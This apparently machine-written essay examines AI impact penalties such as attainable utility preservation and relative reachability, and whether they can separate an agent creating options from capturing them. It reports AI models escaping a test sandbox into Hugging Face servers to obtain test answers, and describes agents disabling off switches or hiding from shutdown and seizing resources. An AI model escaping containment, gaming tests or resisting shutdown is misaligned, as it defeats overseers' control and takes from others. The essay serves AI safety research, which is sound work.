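# Telling option creation from option capture in AI impact measures and power penalties

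## Two ways for an agent to gain power, and what a penalty should do about them

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an action changes the world or changes what anyone can do in it. A designer subtracts that number, as a penalty, from an AI agent's reward so that the agent does its task without large, unrequested effects. One family of impact measures penalizes the agent for changes in its own power, which is roughly its ability to achieve many different goals. An agent can gain power in two ways. In option creation, it makes something new that makes it possible to achieve goals nobody could achieve before. In option capture, it takes the means to a goal from someone who had them. A designer would like a penalty that permits option creation and blocks option capture, but the best-known penalties on power, in their standard form, do not distinguish between the two.

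The question is practical because AI systems now do both kinds of thing. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, largely the work of an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof that a computer can check step by step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking skill, several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained the test's answers there.

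The manuscripts are mostly option creation and the break-in mostly option capture, but neither is a pure case. More than half of the manuscripts' main results still lacked a machine-checked proof in November, and any that are false create no options. The intruding models copied the answers, so Hugging Face kept its data but temporarily lost sole control of its machines.

A single task can also lead an agent to both create options and capture them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that is given the job of proving a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet into computing hardware, because that gives it the best chance of success. The agent has no ill will; it is searching for high-scoring plans, and those that leave the hardware to other people score worse. OpenAI similarly described the July intrusion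 as a case of going to extreme lengths for a rather narrow testing goal. Getting the proof without losing the planet requires a penalty that can distinguish between the creation and capture of options within such a plan.

### What a party can attain

The definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each step, the agent picks an action and the world moves from its current state to another, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function encodes a goal by assigning a number to each combination of state and action. For example, a function that gives 1 for a finished hole and 0 for everything else encodes the goal of drilling a hole.

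Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, today. The value of an action, which researchers write as its Q-value, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can ever after. For a reward function R, a state s and an action a:

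Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Suppose a robot stands beside a drill and earns a reward of 1 for drilling a hole. Picking up the drill now has a Q-value of 0.9, because the robot drills on the next step and the reward arrives one step late. Waiting a step first has a Q-value of 0.81, because the robot can still pick up the drill and make the hole afterward. Waiting only delays the hole by one step, which will matter for the workshop example below.

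Attainable utility is the expected value that a party would get for a given goal if it pursued that goal from now on. The robot's attainable utility for drilling holes is high as long as the drill is within reach, even if it never drills one. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, introduced the idea as a basis for penalties in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He compared having utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

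Power here means a party's attainable utility averaged over many possible goals. Someone who can do one thing superbly and nothing else has very little power, despite having high attainable utility for that one goal. Turner's post quotes a similar, informal definition from Cohen and colleagues, who describe power as a position from which it is relatively easier to achieve arbitrary goals. They point out that the Spanish word for power, *poder*, is also the verb "to be able to". The definition applies to humans, firms and towns as well as machines, although it is harder to estimate what they could do if they tried than what a program could do.

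Auxiliary goals are the goals, other than the agent's task, over which a penalty measures attainable utility. In 2018 Turner used all computable utility functions, which are far too many for any real machine to go through. *Low-impact agency*, a 2023 review by Naiff and Goel, writes the same penalty with a fixed, finite list of reward functions. Turner wants to protect goals that nobody gave the agent because designers often get the goal wrong. His hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals probably stays able to pursue the right one, once its designers have worked out what that is. His thesis gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because no one thought to include credit cards in the reward function.

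Measuring which goals a party can still attain is one way to pick out the changes that matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against measuring the total amount of physical change instead. Suppose a machine calculates that its actions have slightly tipped the Earth's balance, and that this will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and hardly any of those rearrangements matter to anyone.

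Naiff and Goel split the design of an impact measure into three problems: choosing a baseline to compare the result with, measuring the difference, and predicting what an action will do. The baseline can be a state, such as the world on the day someone switched the agent on, or a course of events, such as how the world would go if the agent did nothing now. The choice of baseline determines what counts as a loss. The baseline here is the agent doing nothing, until one of the cases below raises a problem with that choice.

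### Turner's two kinds of departure from inaction

In his post, Turner starts from an everyday notion of bad impact, which one might define as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. He then drops the word "bad", which leaves impact as a change in that ability, whether an increase or a decrease.

Turner pictures an agent's situation as the set of outcomes it could still bring about, and each action as a commitment to part of that set. Compared with doing nothing, some actions narrow the set because they use up things that would have served other goals. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips or fills the universe with pink cars can do very little else afterwards, but painting a few cars pink is harmless by this standard. Other actions, such as getting money or staying switched on, enlarge the set because they leave the agent better placed to pursue almost any goal. Turner calls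 these actions instrumentally convergent.

He also argues that an agent cannot avoid both. If an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. This is because making the favoured outcomes easier to bring about helps with every goal that ranks those outcomes highly, and at least one other computable goal always does. Any plan that serves the agent's goal better than inaction therefore changes at least one of its attainable utilities, and a penalty that measures all of them will detect the change.

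The penalty that Turner built on this is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which charges an agent for changing its own attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals. It is a two-sided penalty: it charges for gains and losses alike. (A one-sided penalty charges for only one of them.)

Penalizing losses needs little defence. Turner's reason for penalizing gains was to neutralize drives he expected in advanced agents whatever their task, including the drives to improve themselves, avoid being switched off, and acquire resources. The underlying worry, stated most plainly in his later thesis, is that agents with badly specified objectives will compete with humans for resources and take them, since "there are only so many resources to go around". If so, growth in an agent's power is a reasonable warning sign of someone else's loss, and it matters little that the penalty doesn't measure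 effects on anyone else.

Turner's example of a high-impact act that enlarges what an agent can do is deriving and using powerful, widely applicable optimization algorithms. Such an invention need not take anything from anyone, and if the agent published the algorithm, other people would be better off too. Seizing a competitor's data centre would fall in the same class, because it would also enlarge what the agent can do. The distinction between narrowing and enlarging depends on how much the agent can do after the act. An enlarging act can be either creation or capture, depending on where the new ability came from and what happened to everyone else's.

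The everyday notion that Turner started from did distinguish the two cases, since a seizure lowers our ability to achieve our goals and an invention that we can all use raises it. Turner lost this distinction in two steps. He first dropped the word "bad", which discarded the direction of the change. He then removed humanity from the measure by using the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy for humanity's, on the grounds that the original was "pretty complicated" and that the agent's version gave more desirable behaviour.

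Both changes seem understandable. Modelling what people could achieve if they tried is hard, and a designer who doesn't trust the agent's goals has some reason to distrust its judgment of what would be good for us. But a penalty that ignores the sign of a change and leaves out other people cannot distinguish giving people options from taking them away, however well it is tuned. The designer has to restore some of the missing information, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to restore.

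### The workshop example

We can compare the candidates by arithmetic in a toy case. A human and an AI agent share a workshop. There are six goals, each with its own tool. Having the tool guarantees attaining the goal, and there is no other way to attain it. The human holds tools 1, 2 and 3, the agent holds tool 4, and tools 5 and 6 do not exist yet. The six goals are the auxiliary goals, and the agent's own task is not one of them.

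Besides doing nothing, the agent has five options. It could take tools 2 and 3 from the human (seizure). It could make tools 5 and 6 and either share them with the human (shared invention) or keep them to itself (withheld invention). It could make and share them in a way that makes the human's tool 1 useless (displacing invention). Or it could make them and keep them to itself, preventing the human from making the same two tools next year as they otherwise would have (pre-emptive invention).

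| What the agent does | Tools that work for the agent | Tools that work for the human | Goals attainable (agent, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 3) |
| Seizure | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Shared invention | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | (3, 5) |
| Withheld invention | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | (3, 3) |
| Displacing invention | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | (3, 4) |
| Pre-emptive invention | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | (3, 3) |

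Each count is the number of goals a party can attain with the tools it has just after the act. If each attained goal is worth 1 and all six goals have equal weight, a party's power is its count divided by six. The agent's power is 1/6 when it does nothing and 3/6 after any of the five acts.

The table assumes that each opportunity must be taken now or lost. This matters because attainable utility counts whatever a party could get from here on, so a tool that the agent could steal tomorrow already adds to its attainable utility today, less a discount for the delay. That is why the robot that waited a step before picking up its drill lost very little. If the seizure stayed open and γ were 0.9, an agent that did nothing today would still have 0.9 for each of goals 2 and 3. The seizure would then appear to add only 0.2 to the agent's total, even though it gains two tools. Because every opportunity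 expires, the table can show the full difference between acting and not acting.

In all five cases, the agent becomes able to achieve exactly two more goals. A penalty that depends only on the change in the agent's own attainable utilities, with equal weight on each goal, is therefore the same for all five. The designer can only make it stronger or weaker. If each act would help the agent's task by the same amount, a penalty strong enough to block the seizure also blocks the shared invention. The cases differ only in the human's column or in the history that the table leaves out.

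The test is whether a penalty blocks the seizure, permits the shared invention, and gives a defensible result in the other three cases. A penalty blocks an act if it outweighs what the agent's task would gain from the act, so that the agent prefers to do nothing; otherwise it permits the act. The seizure is pure capture, since every goal the agent gains is one that the human loses, and the shared invention is pure creation, so a penalty that gets either wrong has failed at its purpose. The other three cases need only a defensible result because reasonable people could disagree about them.

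With the withheld invention, nobody has lost a tool, and the human can do everything it could do before. But the agent can now attain three goals instead of one, matching the human's three, and it alone decides who may use the new tools and what for. AI companies already produce roughly similar cases. When OpenAI released its October manuscripts, it shared the results but not yet the model that had produced them, which it said it was working to release responsibly (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Later that month it claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with them. The committee first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Withholding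 something can be prudent, but it can also be how one party comes to dominate, and counting attainable goals does not distinguish the two.

After the displacing invention, the human can achieve four goals instead of three. But anyone who cared mainly about goal 1 is worse off, and new tools may not make up for that, however many there are. Tool 1 has stopped working for everybody, including the agent, so the loss is not capture as defined above. A new kind of socket that makes people's old plugs useless has the same effect on a small scale. Whether to permit such an act depends on whether gains on some goals can offset losses on others, and any penalty implies an answer to that question, even if its designer never considered it.

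The pre-emptive invention has the same counts as the withheld one, (3, 3), so a penalty based only on those two numbers cannot distinguish them. They differ because, without the pre-emptive invention, the human would have gone from three tools to five within the year, while the agent would still have had only tool 4. Mathematics again has a similar case. Infobae reports that after OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Setting aside the disputed claims, a machine reached a result before two people who were working towards it, though in this case the company published the solution.

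The comparison with doing nothing is less reliable here because its result depends on the date used. The human has lost nothing relative to the tools they hold today, but relative to the tools they would have held next year, they can reach three goals instead of five, the same loss of two goals that the seizure causes.

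## Checking whether one party's gain must be another's loss

A penalty on every gain in an agent's power makes sense if the agent can gain only at someone else's expense. In that case the penalty would discourage no inventions, and a designer could use attainable utility preservation unchanged. So the designer first needs to find out whether the agent's environment allows any option creation.

Turner had reasons to expect that one agent's gain in power would often be another's loss. His catastrophic convergence conjecture is that agents whose goals differ from ours tend to cause catastrophes because power would serve those goals. He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They have the same reward function but still compete, because most goals take resources and each could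 do more with the other out of the way.

Turner allows for exceptions. An agent whose best plan is to do nothing is harmless, even if nobody wanted it to have that goal. He also expects power-seekers to reduce others' power only after a certain point, so an agent might at first gain power without hindering anyone. A designer can't tell from the conjecture where that point lies.

### Power when several parties act

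The workshop table counts what each party can do with its tools, assuming the other doesn't interfere. But what one party can attain usually depends on what the others do. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended the definition of power to cover this. His example is a team project in which each member wants something different from the finished product. You can do very well if your teammates follow your orders and very badly if they sabotage you. Most of the time they pursue their own goals, and your prospects are somewhere in between.

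The formal setting is a Bayesian game. Each player draws a type at random, which determines what the player wants. The players then choose their actions independently, and each receives a reward that depends on everyone's actions and on the player's own type. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, perhaps partly by chance, for each type the player might have. A player's power is the best expected reward the player could get given everyone else's strategies, averaged over the player's possible types:

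Power(i) = E[ max f(t, a) ]

Here t is player i's type, f(t, a) is player i's expected reward from action a if the others keep to their strategies, the maximum is over the actions open to player i, and E is the average over types. Since a type stands for a goal, the formula still gives attainable utility averaged over many goals. It leaves out player i's own strategy because power is what a player could get, whether or not the player gets it.

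### The constant-sum theorem

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, however the game turns out. Chess is an example with c = 0, if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game the players' powers add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c if and only if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

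The proof is short:

1. Take one player with one type. The player's actual strategy earns an average of what the different actions would earn, and an average cannot be higher than the maximum. So the best action earns at least as much as the actual strategy.
2. Averaging over types, the player's power is at least as large as the reward the player actually expects.
3. Adding up over players, the powers total at least as much as the expected rewards. The rewards always total c, so the expected rewards do too.
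4. The two totals are equal only if no player's power exceeds that player's expected reward. That happens exactly when everyone is already playing a best response.

Matching pennies shows what the theorem allows. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1, and if they differ, the payoffs are reversed, so c = 0. Each player has only one type.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Player 1's power | Player 2's power | Total |
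|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes evenly | Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixes evenly | Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both players mix evenly, neither can do better than break even, so both have power 0. Now suppose player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 could win every round by also showing heads, so player 1 has power 1, even while still mixing. Player 2 still faces an even mix, so player 2's power stays at 0. If player 1 then switches to heads, player 2 could win every round by switching to tails, so both have power 1, although they can't both win.

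The total exceeds c by the reward the players forgo by not playing best responses. When both show heads, player 2 loses 1 every round but could win 1, a difference of 2. Stavrianos describes the lost reward as double-counted, because player 2 has the power to correct the mistake and player 1 has the power to exploit it. He also suggests that players' collective power tends to fall as their strategies improve, though in the last row the total rose when player 1 improved its strategy by switching to heads.

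Player 1 has one more unit of power in the second row than in the first only because player 2 has started to play badly. Player 2 has lost no power, so the total rises even though no one has created any options. A rise in total power is therefore poor evidence of option creation unless the penalty's designer knows that everyone was playing well before and after.

To apply the theorem to an agent's act, we can treat the situations with and without the act as two separate games. If both games have the same constant c, and everyone plays best responses in both, the players' powers add up to c in both, so the others together must lose as much power as the agent gains. All gains are then in effect capture, and a penalty on the agent's gains blocks nothing worth having. If the act raises c, however, everyone's power can increase together.

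One early reader, adamShimi, was underwhelmed. He thought the theorem cleanly formalized something obvious, that when one player of a zero-sum game plays better, the others have less chance of getting what they want. Turner agreed that the conclusion seemed intuitive, but said they could now prove it with the same notion of power used for single agents. He added that his own first guess, that the powers would always add up to the constant, was wrong. After rereading the proof, adamShimi was a little more interested, though he noted that the definition requires working out everyone's strategies.

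He seems right that the equilibrium result is unsurprising. The inequality is more useful here because it shows designers how a total can rise when no options have been created. His worry about strategies is also practical, because an agent that computes a penalty from the powers of people around it has to predict how those people will behave. A wrong prediction changes the numbers even if the agent has every tool's location right.

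The theorem also concerns players who choose once, at the same time. Stavrianos planned to extend it to sequential decisions, which are the kind AI agents mostly make. Turner has since added a warning to the post that training a system on a reward shapes its behaviour but need not give it that reward as a goal. A trained agent therefore may not play the best responses that the equality requires.

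### Shared interests and mixed cases

At the opposite extreme, all players receive identical rewards. Stavrianos only conjectures that the players' powers then add up to the sum of their best-case powers. A player's best-case power is what that player could attain if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted.

The conjecture needs a further condition. Suppose two friends want to meet. Each gets 2 if both go to the café, 1 if both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. If both are heading for the station, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so both are playing best responses and each has power 1. Their powers add up to 2, while their best-case powers add up to 4, even though they have no conflict of interest. An AI agent that helped them agree on the café would raise each friend's power to 2 without reducing anyone else's.

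Most real cases lie between the extremes, and no accepted theorem covers them. Stavrianos later proposed measuring how far players' interests agree by taking the highest total reward they can reach together and subtracting the sum of each player's highest possible reward, even if those rewards come from different outcomes. The result is 4 − 4 = 0 for the two friends and 0 − 2 = −2 for matching pennies. He left open how this number relates to the scarcity of power.

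*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies a mixed case in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the environment. It measures the bystander's empowerment, which is how far a party's actions determine its future states in information-theoretic terms, and compares it with the empowerment the bystander would have had under a reference assistant. The bystander's loss is L − G, where L is the loss caused when the assistant chooses certain harmful tradeoffs more often than the reference assistant would, and G is the bystander's net gain, if any, from everything else the assistant does differently.

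If the bystander loses at least δ from each such tradeoff, and the assistant makes these tradeoffs more often by η, then L is at least η × δ. This guarantees a net loss only when η × δ is larger than G. So even here, someone has to estimate the benefits as well as the harms to know whether the bystander is worse off overall.

### Fixed resources and fixed payoffs

Turner defended penalizing gains partly by arguing that resources are limited. Even if they are, that doesn't make the situation constant-sum in the theorem's sense, which is about rewards. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, a post on the terminology of game theory, objects to conflating the two. A theft produces no new property, but the stolen goods may matter far more to the victim than to the thief. An election fills a fixed number of offices, but some results are better for nearly everyone.

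Counting resources can mislead a designer about whether one party's gain must be another's loss. Suppose two people share a lathe that runs for forty hours a week. If one has only the mornings but prefers evenings, and the other has the reverse, a swap makes both better off. A count of hours would miss this gain because the total stays the same. Now suppose two firms care only about which has more machines, so each can gain only at the other's expense. A new factory that gives each of them ten more machines doesn't change who is ahead, but a count of machines would include it as a benefit that neither firm values.

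Even adding up rewards can mislead. If we multiply player 1's rewards in matching pennies by 100, neither player has any reason to play differently. But the rewards now add up to 99 when the coins match and −99 when they don't, so the game is no longer literally constant-sum. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* therefore suggests testing whether a game is "completely adversarial", meaning that whenever one possible outcome is better than another for one player, it is worse for someone else.

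That gives a designer a way to check the environment without adding up different people's rewards. In the workshop, the shared invention leaves both parties able to attain two more goals than they could if the agent did nothing, so creation is possible. But the seizure is also possible there, so a designer who knows that everyone could gain still doesn't know whether they will gain from the act the agent is considering.

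Two philosophers have asked whether seeking power implies disempowering others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a group ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would accept whatever toppings anyone else proposed. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't defer, because I can get my way only if you can't stop me. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. He argues that an agent can be better placed to achieve its goals and still want to benefit humanity or save the whales, so power in this sense doesn't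 by itself imply that anyone else loses it. He also cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options for an AI by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat every gain in an agent's power as capture, but it doesn't rule out capture by a particular agent whose plans conflict with ours. For such an agent, it is more useful to check Tarsney's condition, that the parties want different things and won't defer.

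### Splitting a change into shared and competitive parts

If most situations are mixed, perhaps a designer can separate the mixture by arithmetic. An obvious way is to take the change in each party's options and split it into a shared part, which is the average of the two changes, and a competitive part, which is half the difference between them:

shared part = (agent's change + human's change) / 2

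competitive part = (agent's change − human's change) / 2

The agent's change is then the shared part plus the competitive part, and the human's change is the shared part minus the competitive part. The figures below illustrate this for the workshop example and are not results from a published impact measure. As before, they compare each act with doing nothing.

| What the agent does | Agent's change | Human's change | Shared part | Competitive part |
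|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared invention | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Withheld invention | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Displacing invention | +2 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pre-emptive invention | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on the competitive part looks promising. It charges the seizure 2 and the shared invention nothing, and the other acts fall in between. (If we compare the pre-emptive invention with the tools the human would have had next year, its figures become 0 and 2, the same as for the seizure.)

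But the competitive part measures how far the agent pulls ahead of the human, not how much it takes from the human. The withheld invention has a competitive part of 1 even though the human can still do everything it could do before. If the agent broke its own tool 4 and the human's tool 1, both parties would lose one goal and the competitive part would be 0. A penalty on that part alone would therefore let the agent do any amount of damage, as long as both parties lost equally.

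The shared part can also be positive when one party loses. *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026) gives the example of a deal in which one person gains $5 and another loses $2. The total is $3, and the shared part is $1.50. Whether to accept such losses depends on how the designer weighs different people's gains and losses.

Game theorists have applied the same arithmetic to whole games. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) show that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game and a zero-sum game. Both players receive the average of their payoffs in the team game, while in the zero-sum game one receives half the difference between their payoffs and the other receives the negative of that. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and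 vendor 2 makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place.

Left to themselves, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 makes $300 and vendor 2 makes $100. If vendor 1 took the beach and vendor 2 the airport, they would make $680 in total. The team game splits that total equally, giving each vendor $340. In the zero-sum game, best play by both sides gives vendor 1 $100 and vendor 2 −$100, because vendor 1 is in the stronger position. Adding the two parts gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240. They reach these amounts when vendor 1 makes $600 at the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 for going to the airport.

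Kalai and Kalai do more than average two changes. They start from the payoffs for every combination of choices and work out how both players would act in each part, while the workshop figures compare only two outcomes. A player's competitive advantage in their solution therefore depends on what each side could do to the other, not on how far ahead the player is in the outcome they reach. With vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, half the difference in their profits is $260, but vendor 1's advantage in the solution is only $100.

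Their method also relies on a common unit for payoffs, which the workshop lacks. The vendors can make binding agreements and pay each other, and both value every outcome in dollars, so the average of their payoffs is meaningful. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai explicitly assume that x dollars have utility x for both players, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out many important applications. A human's access to a tool and an AI agent's access to the same tool have no common unit unless the designer chooses one.

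The workshop table gives equal weight to a goal the human can attain and a goal the agent can attain. Suppose instead that a goal the human can attain counts w times as much. The competitive part is then 1 + w for the seizure, 1 for the withheld invention, and 1 − w for the shared invention. With w = 0.5, the seizure has a competitive part of 1.5 and a shared part of 0.5, so a plain theft appears to be partly a joint benefit. The shared invention now has a competitive part of 0.5, even though both parties gain the same two tools.

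The order of the three acts stays the same for any w above 0, but choosing how strongly to apply the penalty gets harder as w shrinks. Suppose each act would improve the agent's performance at its task by 1, and the penalty is the competitive part multiplied by a strength λ. With w = 1, any λ above 0.5 blocks the seizure and permits the shared invention. With w = 0.5, λ has to lie between about 0.67 and 2. With w = 0.1, the range is only about 0.91 to 1.11, and a small error in estimating what an act is worth to the agent would block the invention or permit the seizure. At w = 0, the human's options no longer count, and all five acts get the same penalty again.

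## Penalizing changes in the agent's own power

Attainable utility preservation gives the human's options no weight. In 2021 Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, suggested to Turner that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, regardless of what the robot could have done with it. Turner again said the difficulty of modelling people was a big part of why he measured the robot's options instead, but he also had another reason.

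If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, people can lose only so much. A robot that takes your drill but hands it back when you ask hasn't done you much harm. But this argument holds only if the robot stays under control, and a penalty on power matters most when nobody is sure that it will.

### The penalty term by term

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty in three lines:

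penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here R is the reward for the agent's task, ∅ is doing nothing for one step, and both sums run over the auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the penalty compares what the agent could attain after action a with what it could attain after doing nothing. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference, so the penalty is two-sided and counts both gains and losses. Without them, a gain on one goal could cancel a loss on another.

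Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the choice of units. If the designer wrote 100 for each attained goal instead of 1, both sums would grow a hundredfold and the penalty would stay the same. The division also caps the penalty for losses at λ, which an agent receives if it destroys its ability to do anything at all. The penalty for gains has no cap. The designer chooses λ, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be.

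In the workshop, each of the five acts adds two goals to the agent's one, so the scale is 1 and the penalty is 2 for each. If each act would improve the agent's task reward by 1, any λ above 0.5 blocks all five and any λ below 0.5 permits all five.

### Changing the goals or the sign

The designer might try to fix this by counting only the goals that somebody can already attain (goals 1 to 4), or by keeping all six and penalizing only losses. The table gives the penalty divided by the scale in each version.

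| What the agent does | Six goals, gains and losses | Goals 1 to 4, gains and losses | Six goals, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared invention | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Withheld invention | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacing invention | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-emptive invention | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column looks like a solution, because a large enough λ now blocks the seizure and nothing blocks the inventions. But the inventions are free only because the measure can't register goals 5 and 6. An agent that invented a poison would also pay nothing, as long as the poison didn't help it get hold of tools 1 to 3. (If it did help, the agent's attainable utility for those goals would rise and the penalty would catch it, which is a real strength of measuring what an agent could do.)

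The shorter list of goals also penalizes some harmless inventions. Suppose the agent builds its own copy of tool 2 and leaves the human's alone. It can now attain goal 2, so its penalty is 1, the same as if it had stolen the human's tool. The list separates theft from invention only when inventions serve new goals, and many inventions are other ways to do things people already do.

Penalizing only losses fails for a simpler reason. The agent keeps tool 4 in every case, so it never loses anything. Even the displacing invention incurs no penalty, because the agent never had tool 1.

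The best-known penalty of this one-sided kind is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). It is based on how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world. For every state x, it takes the reachability of x from the baseline, subtracts the reachability of x from the current state, and replaces a negative result with 0. The penalty is the average of these values over all states. Reachability is γ raised to the number of steps needed, so it is 1 for the state the agent is in and falls towards 0 for distant ones. With γ = 1, it is the probability of ever reaching the state.

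Using whole states instead of goals can make the result worse than the zeros in the table, because an irreversible gift can get a larger penalty than a reversible theft. With γ = 1, an agent that has seized tools 2 and 3 gets no penalty from relative reachability, since it could hand them back and so can still reach every arrangement of the workshop that was open to it before. An agent that has published the design of tool 5 can't make everyone forget it, so relative reachability penalizes the agent for every state in which nobody knows the design, all of which are now out of reach.

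Krakovna and colleagues point out that we often care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest weights a designer could learn from human feedback. Weights would help with the forgotten design, since few people want to return to not knowing it. They wouldn't help with the seizure, because the agent can still reach the states that matter, even though the human can't. An account of relative reachability published by the Future of Life Institute also concedes that we might care about some effects that don't decrease future options.

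The sign and size of the agent's own gain therefore do not show whether the gain came from creating options or capturing them. Changing the list of goals can tell particular cases apart, but then the designer is supplying by hand the information that the measure was supposed to provide.

### Why the penalty charges for gains

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in power as well as losses to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. They acknowledge that penalizing gains seems confusing at first, because nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal. But suppose an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. A shut-down agent can't attain any goals, so hiding from the designers raises its attainable utility for nearly all of them. A two-sided penalty counts this as a large gain in power and penalizes it, which a penalty on losses alone does not. Krakovna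 and colleagues report that in small simulated worlds, agents penalized only for losses relative to inaction disabled an off switch that agents with two-sided penalties left alone.

The same paper warns that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a DeepMind safety research post that summarizes this work and Turner's, repeats the warning. It adds that the choice between one-sided and two-sided penalties mattered little in the other test worlds, apart from one case that a better baseline would remove. The case for penalizing gains therefore depends heavily on concern about the off switch. If that is the main worry, penalizing every new ability is a very broad remedy, since most inventions don't affect whether anyone can turn the agent off.

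Turner also worried more broadly about agents accumulating resources, and he accepted the drawbacks of addressing that worry this way. He concedes that AUP impedes agents with good goals just as much as agents with bad ones. In his example, an agent whose designers want it to make the future safe single-handedly would need power to stop dangerous rivals, and AUP probably wouldn't let it have that power. In return, the designer doesn't have to build any information about what people value into the penalty. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who mostly fears catastrophe, but the resulting penalty doesn't permit invention.

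### When the opportunity stays open

The figures so far are based on the workshop table's assumption that every opportunity expires. Suppose instead that goals 2, 3, 5 and 6 are always one step away, with 2 and 3 reached by theft and 5 and 6 by invention. With γ = 0.9, an agent that does nothing has 1 for goal 4 and 0.9 for each of the other four, so the scale is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6.

Seizing tools 2 and 3 then adds only 0.2 to the agent's total, so the penalty is 0.2 divided by 4.6, or about 0.04, down from 2. To block a seizure that improves the agent's task by 1, λ now has to be more than 23, up from 0.5. The penalty is even smaller for a more farsighted agent. With γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 0.0016 and λ has to exceed 623. The penalty for the shared invention shrinks in the same way, so the change doesn't help distinguish the invention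 from the seizure.

The human in the workshop loses two tools only when the agent seizes them, yet one could argue that the small penalty for the seizure is correct. An agent that can take the tools whenever it likes already has power over the human, and taking them adds little to that power. On this view, the penalty should have applied earlier, when the agent acquired the ability to take them. But an agent may have had that ability since it was switched on, in which case the earlier penalty would never apply.

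Turner and colleagues found a similar problem with the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step gives a total of 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step and then disabling it gives γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 for any γ, but the full value of staying on rather than being off for good is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ = 0.996.

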